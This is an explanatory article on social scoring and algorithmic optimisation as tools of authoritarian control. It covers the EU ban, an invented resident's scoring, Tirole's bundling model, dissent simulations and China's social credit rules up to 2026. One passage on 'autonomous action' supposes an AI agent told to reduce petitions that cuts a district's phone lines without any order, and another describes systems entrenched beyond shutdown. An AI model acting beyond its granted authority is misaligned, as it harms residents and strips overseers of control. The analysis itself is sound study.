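# Social scoring and algorithmic optimisation as tools of authoritarian control

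## What social scoring is and what losing control of it means

Social scoring means giving people a number, grade or label that sums up their recorded conduct, and treating them better or worse because of it. States have kept files on their subjects for centuries, but digital records make those files easy to combine, and software can sort millions of people by what the files contain. The best-known case, China's social credit system, is a collection of blacklists, credit records and local scoring schemes, though outsiders often take it for a single national score. The political worry is that a government could use such tools to reward obedience and punish dissent across a whole population, with few arrests. A less familiar worry is that the system may stop serving the government itself.

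The European Union's AI Act bans social scoring by AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the result leads to bad treatment in an unrelated area of life or treatment out of proportion to the conduct. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* define "score" broadly to include a number between 0 and 1, a ranking or a label, and apply the ban to companies as well as governments. Because the ban covers only AI systems, it presumably would not apply to a town whose clerks add up points by hand from a printed table, whatever the effect on residents.

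### Scores, blacklists and risk flags

A social score is a number or grade based on records of a person's conduct in several areas of life, and it has consequences for that person. An ordinary credit score can be calculated in the same way, but from a much narrower set of records. FICO, the company behind the standard American credit score, bases about 35% of the score on payment history, 30% on amounts owed and 15% on the length of the credit history (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019, *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*). The score estimates only the risk of lending to that person, and lenders use it to decide about loans. The European Commission considers credit scoring to be outside the EU's ban on social scoring as long as it uses only relevant financial data and complies with consumer protection law.

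A credit score can start to work like a social score, though, without anyone announcing one. Cristianini and Scantamburlo point out that employers, landlords and utility companies can also ask for credit checks. Once they do, a missed card payment can stop someone from renting a flat.

A blacklist is a public or shared list of people or firms who lose certain rights or services until the authority takes them off it. It is cruder than a score because a debtor, for example, is either listed or not. Some Chinese authorities also keep "red lists" of people who earn preferential treatment.

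Scores and blacklists are based on things a person has done, whereas a risk flag marks someone a system predicts may cause trouble, before anyone has shown that they committed an offence. One example in the Commission's guidelines is a refugee camp where cameras and motion sensors feed an assessment of which migrants might try to abscond, so a migrant can be flagged without having tried to leave or even considered it.

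### One resident in the loop

Irena is an invented resident of an invented city. Her city resembles one in a scenario from the European Commission's guidelines, where the municipality rates residents' trustworthiness and withdraws benefits from those who do too little volunteering, return library books late, put rubbish out on the wrong day or fall behind on local taxes.

The city first collects the records held by the library, the refuse service and the tax office. Some arrive automatically, and staff type in others.

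Then it turns the records into a score. Irena starts with 1,000 points, as residents of Suining county did in an early Chinese trial, where they lost 50 points for a drunk-driving conviction. She loses 5 for a library book, 10 for rubbish and 30 for a tax payment that arrived a month late. That leaves her with 955, just above the 950 needed for grade A. In spring she signs a petition against the demolition of a market. The city takes off another 50 points, which drops her to 905 and grade B.

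Her neighbours see only the B, so they can't tell whether she dodges taxes or criticises the mayor. This is an example of bundling, which combines political obedience and ordinary good conduct into one score so that observers cannot separate them.

Next comes the consequence. Grade B costs Irena her priority for a public flat and brings extra inspections.

Now people adapt. Irena signs up for three Saturday clean-ups at 15 points each, which brings her back to exactly 950. She registers at each one and leaves after ten minutes. She does not sign the next petition. A friend whose own grade is fragile stops calling her. Sociologists call this kind of response "reactivity", and Cristianini and Scantamburlo illustrate it with universities that hired "ranking managers" and changed internal rules to climb league tables. Officials adapt too. If a district chief's promotion depends on the average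 score in his district, he has a reason to log clean-up hours that nobody worked.

Finally, the city compares the results with what it wanted and revises the rules. Petitions have fallen and volunteering has doubled, so it raises the deduction for petitions to 80 points and starts again.

Engineers call this arrangement a feedback controller. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a target and switches the heating on or off. Cristianini and Scantamburlo show that scoring fits the same pattern, with records as the sensor and rewards and penalties in place of the heating. The analogy is useful but limited, because residents, unlike a room, learn how the system works and change their behaviour in response.

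The thermostat also measures what its owner cares about, but the city cannot observe trustworthiness or loyalty, so it has to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what it wants. Logged clean-up hours are a proxy for public spirit, and Irena's example shows how much the two can differ.

### Clerk, classifier, agent

Optimisation, which happens at the revision step, means repeatedly adjusting rules, messages or a model to raise a chosen measure. A committee that edits a points table once a year is optimising, but slowly. The process can become much faster and stranger, depending on who or what makes the adjustments.

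In the simplest arrangement, a clerk works out scores from a table. Anyone who has the table can recompute Irena's 905 and find the line that lost her the flat. Much real scoring is close to this. Yu and Creemers, in *Automating Governance and Data-Driven Scoring in China*, describe some functions of the social credit system as traditional bureaucratic data collection and entry, aided by a messaging app.

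A trained classifier is a program that has learned from past cases how to sort new ones. Suppose the city trains one on the records of people who organised protests in earlier years, and the program then assigns every resident a probability of doing the same. Irena gets 0.07, perhaps because of the petition and her frequent calls to a brother who once led a strike. The city flags anyone whose predicted risk is above a threshold, which it has set at 0.05, so it flags Irena. She has no plans to organise anything, which makes her a false positive, a person who is flagged but innocent by the regime's own standard. Her neighbour Pavel, who prints leaflets in his cellar and owns no smartphone, gets 0.01. He is a false negative, a real case that the system misses.

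Raising the threshold reduces false flags but misses more organisers. In an invented example, a city has 500,000 adults, 500 of whom will organise a protest this year. At a low threshold, the classifier flags 400 of the organisers and 2% of everyone else, or 9,990 people. Of the 10,390 people flagged, only about one in twenty-six is an organiser. A higher threshold wrongly flags only 0.2% of the others, or 999 people, but it catches 200 organisers and misses 300. The same trade-off arises whenever the predicted behaviour is rare. A nervous ruler will want the low threshold, and his police will then have to watch everyone it flags.

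An AI agent also chooses actions. Given a goal such as "reduce petitions", it works out which residents to message, what to say to them, and whose inspection to bring forward. It can try a thousand wordings in a week and keep the ones that lower the number of petitions. When a clerk applies a rule, the official in charge knows the rule and the penalty in advance. With a classifier he knows the penalty but usually can't state the rule, and with an agent he may not know either until afterwards.

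### The ruler's problem with his own staff

A ruler who uses social scoring depends on ministries, which depend on city officials, who depend on the companies that write the software. This creates what economists and political scientists call the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent) whose aims differ from the principal's and whom the principal cannot fully watch. Here, "agent" covers people and firms as well as programs.

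Scoring is partly an attempt to solve that problem. Yu and Creemers report that the Chinese government expects automation to reduce local officials' discretion, and with it their corruption, by taking decisions away from them or exposing them to more scrutiny. But people still have to enter the data. The same chapter describes grassroots staff so overloaded with data entry that they fake records to meet their targets and pass doctored information up to their superiors. The centre therefore still receives false reports, now as data instead of on paper.

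Automation also brings new agents. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) examine whether each standard assumption of principal-agent theory holds when a public office hands work to AI. Most hold with small changes. For instance, a program has no selfish motives, but biased training data or a badly specified objective can still push its output away from what the office wanted. The assumption that holds least well is that the principal dictates the terms, because governments often buy standard tools from outside vendors and struggle to take the task back after the software has replaced human expertise.

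Wuttke and colleagues were writing about democracies and ran their survey experiment in the United Kingdom, but their logic probably applies more strongly to an autocrat. If Irena has no court or newspaper to complain to, the ruler loses one of the easiest ways of learning that her record is wrong. Human supervisors inside the system may not catch such errors either. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six state AI systems in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It found that one of the features that enabled authoritarian practices was weak compliance by the systems' users, which nullified the human oversight meant to catch errors.

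### Four ways to lose control

A ruler who uses social scoring relies on scores to understand society and on people and firms to carry out decisions. The ruler comes to need the system more as other ways of governing weaken, and may let software make some decisions. Each of these dependencies can fail in a different way.

Metric drift happens when a score stops measuring what its designers built it to measure. In Irena's city, ten-minute appearances at clean-ups come to count as civic devotion. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once it becomes a target. Drift can also affect the rulers themselves. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) warned that AI can undermine autocracies by reinforcing their own "ideologies and fantasies". MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized* quoted the passage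 before publication.

Capture occurs when officials or vendors use the system for their own ends. In the Chinese province of Henan, officials manipulated the pandemic health codes of certain people to keep them from gathering to protest. Even this is not a clear case of capture, because the officials acted in the name of stability, which their superiors also wanted. Yu and Creemers describe the local cadres who took the blame as scapegoats. Outsiders seldom know what the central authorities wanted, so they can seldom tell capture from excess zeal.

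Entrenchment means that nobody can correct the system or shut it down without consequences its owner won't accept. A city that has dismissed its housing officers, for example, may go on allocating flats by a score it knows to be wrong. Wuttke and colleagues attribute this to lost skills and sunk costs. Sania and colleagues add a political cause: when many bodies share a fragmented system, accountability is so dispersed that no one can end it. The people being scored get stuck too, because staying out puts them at a greater disadvantage as more people and services join. Entrenchment concerns a tool and can constrain even the ruler. Lock-in is broader and means that a political order has become very hard to change, from inside or outside, for a very long time.

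The remaining failure is autonomous action, in which an AI component acts outside the authority it was given. An agent told to reduce petitions might suspend a whole district's phone lines without an order from any official. Lawyers have never expected perfect obedience from human agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a standard American restatement of agency law, which says that "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that software won't be perfectly obedient either, because a strong state relies on loyalty, honour and the threat of punishment, and none of these works on a program. That is a long-term forecast, and an obvious objection is that a ruler can switch a program off, though this objection is weaker if entrenchment has come first.

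None of these failures need help Irena. A score that has drifted into nonsense can still cost her the flat.

### Kinds of evidence

The evidence is patchy on whether real systems produce obedience, and on the separate question of whether their owners lose control of them. Economists can model how people would respond to a score, but they have to assume what those people know and want, and the assumptions may be false. Official rules show what a government ordered, which can differ greatly from what happened. Fieldwork shows more of what happens in practice, but only where researchers can get access. Leaked files and software analysis provide evidence about the police and censors, though usually only fragments from one place and time. Sania and colleagues acknowledge "inherent information gaps" in their material, and they could include only systems with enough public documentation in English.

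Case reports from political crises show a tool being used against real people, but they rarely establish how common the practice is or what would have happened without it. Statistical studies cover many more places, but governments put surveillance where they already expect unrest, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. In surveys, people under an authoritarian government may hide what they think, and experiments tend to replace real penalties with mild or imaginary ones.

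Research on how scores and predictions lose accuracy comes largely from schools, lenders and welfare offices, and may not apply to a security service. Public inquiries and courts can force officials to hand over documents, but mostly in countries where people are free to sue. Arguments about advanced AI are supported by the least evidence, since much of what they describe has not happened yet.

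## Economic models of how a score produces obedience

In Jean Tirole's *Digital Dystopia* (2021), a score gets its political power from bundling, which left Irena's neighbours guessing at the reason for her B. Tirole, an economist at the Toulouse School of Economics, asked whether a government could suppress dissent without police or propaganda, using only its control over what people learn about each other. He concluded that it could, at least where people deal mostly with strangers and few feel strongly about politics. He calls the paper an exercise in "(social) science fiction" and does not claim that governments or platforms have created such a society on any large scale.

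### What each person weighs

Everyone in the model makes two choices. The first is whether to help others (a = 1) or not (a = 0), for example by dealing honestly with a customer. The second is whether to comply politically (b = 1) or dissent (b = 0). Dissent can be as mild as reading a book the state disapproves of.

A good deed costs the person who does it c and benefits someone else by e. People differ in their motivation to do good, v, which lies between 0 and 1. They can also differ in θ, the psychological cost of toeing the line, which is negative for someone who enjoys it. Finally, they want others to think well of them. The weight μ measures how much a person cares about her reputation with close ties, such as family and friends, who see for themselves how she behaves. The weight ν does the same for strangers, who know only what a published score tells them. Her payoff is:

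(v·e − c)·a + μ·(reputation with close ties) + ν·(reputation with strangers) − θ·b

Here, "reputation" means the v that an observer would expect her to have, given what the observer knows. In the basic model, nobody cares about anyone else's θ. For example, a landlord wants a tenant who pays the rent and does not care whether she admires the president.

In Tirole's model, the government maximises W + γ·E[b], where W is people's average welfare, E[b] is the share who comply, and γ is the value the government places on compliance. At γ = 0 it cares only about welfare, and a higher γ means a more autocratic government. Reputation drops out of W because he treats one person's gain in standing as another's loss.

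If the government publishes each person's honesty and political compliance separately, a landlord looks only at honesty. Compliance then earns nobody any credit, so people comply only if they like doing so, as they would without a score.

If the government gives a good grade only to people who both behave well and comply, an honest dissenter gets the same bad grade as a cheat. If she wants strangers to know that she is honest, she has to comply too. The government has made obedience a condition of something people already want, a reputation for decency.

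Tirole finds a commercial version of this at Booking.com, where the default ranking of hotels depends partly on guests' ratings and on whether the hotel pays its commission on time. A hotel that pays late may therefore lose bookings from travellers who have no interest in the commission.

### A worked illustration

The following simplified example uses invented numbers. Motivation v is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a good deed brings a benefit of e = 1 at a cost of c = 0.8, and complying costs everyone θ = 0.1. People care only about strangers, so μ = 0 and ν = 0.4. (Tirole's own analysis of this case assumes that c is at least as large as e, so that nobody does good unobserved. The example relaxes that.)

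Without a score, strangers learn nothing, and only people with v above 0.8 do the good deed. That is 20% of the population.

With separate disclosure, everyone whose v is above some cutoff acts well. The average v is halfway between the cutoff and 1 for people above it, and halfway between 0 and the cutoff for people below it, so the two averages always differ by 0.5. A good reputation is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. For the person exactly at the cutoff, v − 0.8 + 0.2 = 0, which gives v = 0.6, so 40% act well. Nobody complies, because compliance lowers a person's payoff by 0.1 and brings no benefit.

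With bundling, a good grade also requires not dissenting, which lowers a person's payoff by 0.1, and the grade still brings 0.2. The cutoff now solves v − 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0, so it rises to 0.7, and 30% of people both behave well and refrain from dissent. None of them would do better by behaving well and dissenting, since they would gain 0.1 but lose a reputation worth 0.2.

| | Cutoff v | Act well | Comply | Average welfare W |
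|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.8 | 20% | 0% | 0.22 |
| Separate disclosure | 0.6 | 40% | 0% | 0.40 |
| Bundled score | 0.7 | 30% | 30% | 0.285 |

People with v between 0.6 and 0.7 would have behaved well under separate disclosure, but under bundling they neither behave well nor comply. That loss and the discomfort of those who comply against their inclination reduce average welfare by 0.115. The government gets compliance from 30% of the population, so it will bundle if γ is above 0.115 / 0.3, or about 0.38. Tirole proves more generally that a government bundles when γ is above a certain level and doesn't when γ is below it.

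In this example, every resident is also better off in the bottom row than in the top one. Even someone who never does a good deed gains, because 30% of the people he deals with are now honest instead of 20%, and this outweighs the damage to his own reputation. Residents who are not shown the middle row, and so compare a bundled score only with no score at all, may sincerely welcome it. Tirole makes the same point about the popularity of scores, and he expects governments to present a bundled score as a cure for mistrust.

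The arrangement is fragile, though. If the burden of complying is 0.25 for everyone instead of 0.1, the good grade is no longer worth earning. The 20% who would behave well anyway still do, but everyone else neither behaves well nor complies. Compared with separate disclosure, the government gets half as much good behaviour and no more obedience.

Tirole also solves a version in which people choose how much good to do and how much to comply, and the score is a weighted sum of the two. If motivation (v) and dislike of complying (θ) are unrelated, the ruler gets the most compliance by setting the ratio of its weight to the weight on good conduct equal to the spread of v divided by the spread of θ. The ruler can give compliance more weight when people differ greatly in honesty, because strangers then pay close attention to scores. If people differ greatly in their politics, a score that weights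 compliance heavily is a poor guide to honesty, and people stop caring about it. At the ruler's best weight, the score increases good conduct by half as much as it would without bundling.

### Friends and rival scores

If everyone in the example interacts with close ties instead of strangers, so that μ = 0.4 and ν = 0, the cutoff is 0.6 again and nobody complies, whatever grade the government publishes. Irena's brother already knows whether she returns what she borrows, so he doesn't need the city to tell him. Tirole shows that in a society with only such relationships, people can behave exactly as they would under separate disclosure. He adds that friends who see only part of a person's conduct may still learn something from the score, so in practice close ties would weaken bundling more often than they defeat it.

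He remarks in a footnote that Uyghurs in China have strong ties and a higher cost of compliance than the rest of the population. By his reasoning, a government that relied on reputation alone would get little obedience from them.

A competing score from a private company would be just as damaging. With the same data, the company would leave politics out, because its customers want to know who is reliable. Strangers would then consult its rating instead of the government's, which amounts to separate disclosure. The state therefore has to keep rivals out, or at least obscure. Tirole wonders whether this is one reason private credit-rating schemes in China did not receive permanent licences, but says he does not know.

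### Guilt by association

Irena's friend stopped calling because her own grade was at risk. Tirole models this by letting a person's score depend on whom they associate with. People first decide whether to comply, and potential partners can see their choice. They then choose partners by mutual consent and decide whether to treat them well. Finally, the government gives a good grade only to people who complied, treated their partners well and had no dissenters among their contacts.

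In a society of strangers, people who want the good grade, whom Tirole calls model citizens, now refuse to deal with dissenters. Under simple bundling, people with no hope of a good grade, or no interest in one, would comply only if they liked complying. Now they may also comply to avoid being shunned by the model citizens, who treat their partners well.

If each contact has a value k in itself, on top of the benefit e from being well treated, someone with a bad grade gains from complying when θ is less than the share of model citizens multiplied by (e + k). The pressure on each person therefore depends on how many others already comply, so the same rules can produce either widespread compliance or very little.

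In the example, suppose that everyone complies and the 40% with v above 0.6 are model citizens. A lone dissenter would save 0.1 and lose at least 0.4 × 1 in good treatment, so he complies. Now suppose that everyone dissents. To earn a good grade, a person would have to cut off virtually everyone she knows, and by Tirole's condition that isn't worth it if k is 0.2 or more. Both situations sustain themselves with the same population and scoring rule. Which one a city ends up in depends on what its residents expect of each other, and the model doesn't cover how a city might move from one to the other.

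Close ties protect people here too, but less reliably. If everyone cares only about close ties, one possible outcome is that nobody complies and nobody shuns anyone. If most relationships are with strangers and a few are close, model citizens may drop even a close friend who dissents, since keeping her would damage their standing with everyone else. Tirole points to East Germany, where people cut valuable ties for fear of surveillance far cruder than today's, and to religious communities that expel members. In the Pennsylvania case *Bear v. Reformed Mennonite Church*, the church had excommunicated a man partly for criticising its excommunication policy.

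### How well the assumptions hold

Tirole's model applies to a grade that strangers can see and that combines political and ordinary conduct. China's national blacklists and red lists fit it poorly. A list of people who ignored court judgments, for example, reports only one kind of conduct, so it works like separate disclosure and should create no pressure to comply politically. Cristianini and Scantamburlo note that the planning document for 2014–2020 does not refer to any scoring method, but the lack of a number does not rule out the model, since Tirole's score has only two values. The model fits local schemes better, provided they deduct points for petitioning as well as for littering.

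Residents must also understand the rule, or they can't respond to it. One Chinese local programme that Tirole mentions, "Honest Qingzhen", scored people on more than 1,000 criteria, and probably few residents could have named fifty of them. Tirole's answer is that people learn by word of mouth which criteria really count. He may be right, but testing this requires fieldwork in places such as the scoring city known as Meritown, because a model can't settle it. He also allows that strangers might overestimate how far a grade reflects honesty, particularly when scoring is new, which would help the ruler.

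The government also has to stick to its scoring rule. If officials decide grades after the fact and dislike dissenters even slightly, they will be tempted to give every dissenter a bad grade and every loyalist a good one, including loyalists who cheat. Strangers then have no reason to look at the grades, so the pressure to comply disappears. Tirole shows that this can happen whenever people can't observe how the government calculates the score. Even a vengeful ruler would therefore do better to commit to a rule in advance.

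This argument applies to shame, however, and seems much weaker for material penalties. A railway clerk can refuse to sell a ticket to someone on a list without believing that the list is fair, and that person still loses the journey. Tirole briefly considers such penalties and finds that bundling still raises compliance, at least if the penalties are not too large. But he did not design the model to explain them, and in China they are a large part of the consequences of being on a list.

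People must also care a good deal about strangers' opinions. In the example, a good grade is worth 0.5 × ν, so compliance disappears once ν falls below 0.2. Widespread dissent also reduces the stigma of a bad grade, because the holder can say she got it for her politics. With these numbers, the effect is small. If half the population would never comply, the difference in reputation between good and bad grades falls from 0.5 to about 0.42, and the share of the other half who comply falls from 30% to about 27%. Open admiration for dissenters would presumably weaken the score more, but the basic model excludes it by assuming that nobody cares about anyone else's politics.

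Tirole also treats the government as a single actor with accurate records, so his model leaves out Irena's ten-minute clean-ups and the district chief's invented hours. Computer scientists study one part of this problem, how people adapt to an algorithm that sorts them, and call it "strategic classification".

### An authority that adjusts its own rules

In Tirole's model, the government works out the best scoring rule in advance. Real governments are more likely to adjust theirs by trial and error, and Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025) simulated an authority that does this in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*. The authority sets how much dissent it tolerates, how much it watches and how severely it punishes. People differ in how much dissent they want to express and how willing they are to risk punishment for it. They know the authority's settings, or have rough estimates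 of them, and choose how much dissent to express.

More surveillance can silence people well before it becomes total. Take a person of boldness 1 who faces zero tolerance and a punishment of severity 2 that rises in proportion to the offence. If the authority notices the mildest dissent 20% of the time, the model's formula has her speaking up to a level of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 40% the level is 0.08, and from 50% onwards she says nothing. (These numbers are invented too.)

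An authority can silence any population by tolerating nothing, watching everything and threatening a punishment too severe for even the boldest to risk. If people believe the threat, the authority never has to carry it out. But an authority that starts out moderate doesn't know how bold people are, and punishing them is a burden to it, as is their dissent. So in the simulation it changes one setting slightly at random, keeps the change if the combined burden falls, and reverses it otherwise.

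In one run with 100,000 simulated people, the authority began by tolerating little dissent, but its surveillance and punishments were too weak to enforce that limit. Punishing nearly everyone would have been expensive, so it became more tolerant until, after about 250 rounds, it allowed all dissent. Over the next 500 rounds, it gradually lowered its tolerance again while raising surveillance and the severity of punishment. The most outspoken people reduced their dissent a little at a time to stay within the limit. The authority could arrive at this crackdown without planning it, by keeping whatever had lowered its costs the last time.

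Daymude and colleagues find that if enough people accept punishment at the start, harsher policies burden the authority more than they benefit it, and it may never adopt them. That conclusion depends on punishment taking a lot of the authority's resources. Deducting points automatically takes very few, so a scoring system might weaken this defence, although the model does not include scoring.

### When the opposition has the same technology

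Both models leave out the ruler's risk of losing power. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) puts that risk at the centre. In its model, a government chooses how much effort to put into preventive repression, the paper's term for stopping opponents from organising at all, and an opposition group chooses how much effort to put into organising. Better technology makes both easier.

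Preventive repression always rises with technology in this model, because repression takes fewer resources and the government anticipates that its opponents can organise more easily. The second reason is enough on its own, so even a technology that helps only the opposition leads to more repression. The opposition may organise more or less, because organising takes fewer resources but is also more likely to fail.

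Better technology may not make the ruler safer. He falls only if a movement survives the early repression and then succeeds, so his risk is the product of two probabilities. Suppose better technology raises his chance of stopping a movement at the start from 50% to 60%. If it also raises a surviving movement's chance of success from 20% to 30%, his risk rises from 10% to 12%. If the movement's chance rises only to 22%, his risk falls to 8.8%. Dragu and Lupu conclude that technology can make a regime either more or less likely to survive. They also warn against judging surveillance by the protests that break out, since its main effect may be to prevent protests from starting.

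### What the ruler can no longer learn

The economist Ronald Wintrobe argued that the more a ruler represses people, the less he knows about how many of them oppose him, because frightened people hide what they think. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, introduce this idea with the example of Nicolae Ceaușescu, who died within days of a speech he gave in central Bucharest on 21 December 1989. He was evidently shocked when the crowd, which party officials had assembled for him, jeered.

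In the model, the ruler may be popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both see a public signal, such as a cheering crowd. A popular ruler always gets cheers, but an unpopular one sometimes gets them too, and more often when the regime is more repressive. The ruler can then mobilise his security forces, which is costly but makes him safe, or hold back and remain at risk.

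In an invented case, a ruler and his opposition both start out thinking there is a 40% chance that he is popular, and the opposition will challenge him if it thinks the chance that he is unpopular exceeds 30%. Under light repression, an unpopular ruler gets cheers 20% of the time. Cheering then raises the chance that he is popular to 77%, so the opposition stays at home and he doesn't need to mobilise. Under heavy repression, an unpopular ruler gets cheers 80% of the time, and the same cheering raises the chance to only 45%. Now the opposition will challenge him unless he mobilises. He may then spend resources on a threat that doesn't exist, but if he doesn't mobilise, he has a 55% chance of losing power.

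More repression can therefore leave a ruler worse off. But it also makes mobilisation easier, and at very high levels of repression he mobilises every time. The danger is greatest at intermediate levels, where repression is strong enough to make praise worthless but too weak to make constant mobilisation easy.

A partly rigged election can help the ruler, because it gives the opposition a more believable signal. In the invented case, the best design lets a popular ruler win every time and an unpopular one win 36% of the time. Without mobilising, the ruler then has a 65% chance of surviving instead of 45%. Gehlbach and colleagues find that having this option can lead a ruler to choose more or less repression, depending on how easily he can build the apparatus.

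A bundled score could leave a ruler with Ceaușescu's problem. In the worked illustration, 30% of people comply and all of them dislike doing so, so a ruler who read that figure as support would be badly wrong. The model is little help in judging whether phone records and private messages would reveal what a crowd conceals, because it assumes that the ruler sees the same signal as everyone else. But according to the paper, people in a repressive state censor themselves even in private conversations with old acquaintances. If they do the same on their phones, closer surveillance would give the ruler a fuller record of what people are willing to let him hear.

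## Official rules and fieldwork on China's social credit system

The kind of score that Tirole modelled has existed in at least one Chinese city, which researchers call "Meritown". Its government gave every adult a single score and lowered it for petitioning as well as for drunk driving. But no such score covers the whole country, and since about 2020 the central government has tried to limit the penalties that local officials can attach to a person's record.

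### Four systems under one name

The social credit system has four main parts, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a research brief about Meritown. The first two are blacklists for serious violations of the law and a government-run system of financial credit reports. The third is commercial ratings run by technology companies, such as Zhima Credit (also called Sesame Credit), which use algorithms to predict whether a customer is creditworthy. The fourth, and the only one that works like Irena's scheme, is run by some city governments, which collect records of residents' behaviour and reward or punish them based on those records.

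### From a planning outline to a law that has not passed

The State Council, China's cabinet, started the national social credit project in 2014 with a planning outline covering 2014 to 2020. Its stated aim was to raise trust in Chinese society. *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China* (Chen and Grossklags, 2025) quotes its best-known promise, to let trustworthy people go anywhere while "making it hard for the discredited to take a single step".

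Chen and Grossklags found that national policies did not define "social credit." Provinces and cities defined it in their own regulations, in nearly identical words, as the state of meeting one's legal duties and keeping one's agreements. In practice, officials collect "social credit information" much more widely than this definition suggests, from almost every area of life.

Cities also designed much of the system. Suining began its points trial in 2010, before there was a national plan. Between 2017 and 2023, the central government chose 130 cities and districts as models, in four rounds. They included all 11 of the larger cities in Zhejiang, a rich coastal province, but none in Qinghai, a poor western one. The central government also grades cities on how well they carry out the project, which gives mayors a reason to build things that inspectors can see.

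By 2020, central officials were trying to rein in local ones. That December, the State Council's general office issued guidance that allows officials to record conduct as a breach of trust only if a national catalogue or a local regulation covers it. The guidance also requires any penalty to be based on legislation or a policy document from the central leadership. Local regulations count as legislation, so cities keep some discretion.

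In November 2022 the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry that leads the project, published a draft social credit law for comment. China had still not enacted it by January 2026, according to NPC Observer's page tracking the bill, *Social Credit System Development Law*. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's plan for the year (全国人大常委会, 2026) lists 15 bills for further review, 19 for first review and many projects in preparation, but not the social credit law.

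The plan does not settle the matter, because legislators sometimes pass measures it does not name, as they did when they revised the National Defense Mobilization Law in August 2026. They did not adopt a social credit law at that session, which Xinhua covered in *China passes healthcare security law, appoints civil affairs minister* (2026). They also did not adopt one in June, according to Xinhua's *China's top legislature concludes standing committee session* (2026), or on 6 November, when the draft was almost four years old, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

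Cities have continued to legislate without it. Chaoyang, in the north-eastern province of Liaoning, adopted *Social Credit Regulations* (朝阳市社会信用条例, 2026) in June, and the province approved them in July. The regulations define social credit in much the same words that Chen and Grossklags found elsewhere. The 2020 guidance gives a city that wants its own penalties good reason to pass such regulations.

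### What Beijing says the system is for

In March 2025 the general offices of the Communist Party and the State Council issued 23 measures for the social credit system. They called the system a foundation of the market economy and said its purpose was a unified national market, fair competition and "high-quality development". Under the first measure, a government department that breaks a commitment in a tender, an investment deal or a public-private partnership has this entered on its credit record and cannot apply for certain state funds, pilot projects and awards.

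The measures are thus partly another attempt to solve the ruler's problem with his own staff. They were also slow to reach local departments. A district of Chongqing forwarded them to its departments only in May 2026, fourteen months after the date on the original, in *Notice on Forwarding the Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System* (重庆市渝中区发展和改革委员会, 2026).

Most of the rules that followed concern companies, debts and contracts, although a stated purpose proves little about motives. On 29 March 2026 the State Council's general office published a plan for evaluating companies' credit, which lcbackerblog's *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026) reproduces in Chinese and English. The government will set uniform rules for these evaluations and for publishing the results, partly to help small firms borrow, according to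 Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026).

Local schemes currently differ widely. Chen and Grossklags describe schemes in which departments combine their records on a firm into one score, then use it to decide how closely to inspect the firm and whether to favour it in government procurement. A firm needs 850 points to rate as "excellent" in Zhejiang but 800 in a city in Hunan.

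The main change for individuals in 2026 was a tighter list of what officials may record and how they may punish it. In April, GMT8 Press' *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (2026) reported that the planning ministry and other departments had issued a catalogue with 13 categories of credit information and a list of 14 penalties. The penalty list is meant to stop localities and departments from expanding the penalties and to keep one lapse from counting against a person for life, according to *Promoting Honesty with More Effective Incentives* (以更有效的激励机制促进诚实守信, 2026), an editorial in the financial newspaper Yicai.

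The same editorial welcomed a new national list of rewards, which covers 25 categories of trustworthy people and organisations and more than 200 benefits, including fewer inspections, faster service at government counters, easier boarding at airports and perks from internet platforms. Government departments decide who qualifies. In Tirole's model, only the difference between a good grade and a bad one matters, so withholding a reward from petitioners could push people towards obedience just as a penalty would, even if penalties are capped.

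The number of blacklists is also still growing. The national financial regulator's rules for a list of serious offenders took effect on 1 October 2026. The ministries that narrowed the penalties in the 2026 edition of their list can widen them in a later one, because no national law fixes the limits.

### Getting a record repaired

Since 1 April 2026, national rules have set out how to clear a bad record. The Taiwanese news site udn explained them to businesses in *Analysis of the New Credit Repair Rules* (從投行看大陸／信用修復新規分析). Authorities now sort breaches into three grades. They normally keep minor breaches private, such as those that bring a small fine or involve a late annual report, and can publish them for three months at most. Ordinary breaches stay public for three months to a year, and serious ones, such as those that lead to a firm losing its licence, for one to three years.

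A firm with an ordinary breach must correct it, wait out the minimum period and sign a promise of good conduct. It then applies through the government's Credit China website or at a local counter. The office that recorded the breach has three working days to say whether it will consider the application and seven more to decide. This is quick, but a firm in dispute with an office depends on that same office for relief.

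According to *No Easy Door to Credit Repair* (信用修复没有方便之门, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Economic Daily, officials repair a credit record by changing its label from "unrepaired" to "repaired" and leave the facts in place. The article also urges courts to delete the entries of debtors who comply. This most likely means that a debtor's name is removed from the court's public list while older records of the breach remain elsewhere. A future government could still use those records for another purpose.

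Credit repair is free, but Economic Daily reports that illegal agencies forge official documents, promise more than the policy allows and charge debtors at every step.

### How the court blacklist works

The list of people and firms that ignore court judgments carries some of the harshest penalties in the system. Suppose a court orders a builder named Zhao to pay a supplier 200,000 yuan, and he doesn't. The supplier asks the court to enforce the judgment. The court sends Zhao a notice that orders him to pay and to report what he owns, and warns him about the list.

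Under Supreme People's Court rules issued in 2013 and revised in 2017, the court can list Zhao if he can pay but refuses, if he hides his assets, or if he lies in his report. It cannot list him merely for having no money. The court publishes his name in a national database that anyone can search, and shares it with government departments and companies. It can also issue a separate order banning him from luxuries such as flights, high-speed trains and expensive hotels. Courts can impose this ban on debtors who are not on the list.

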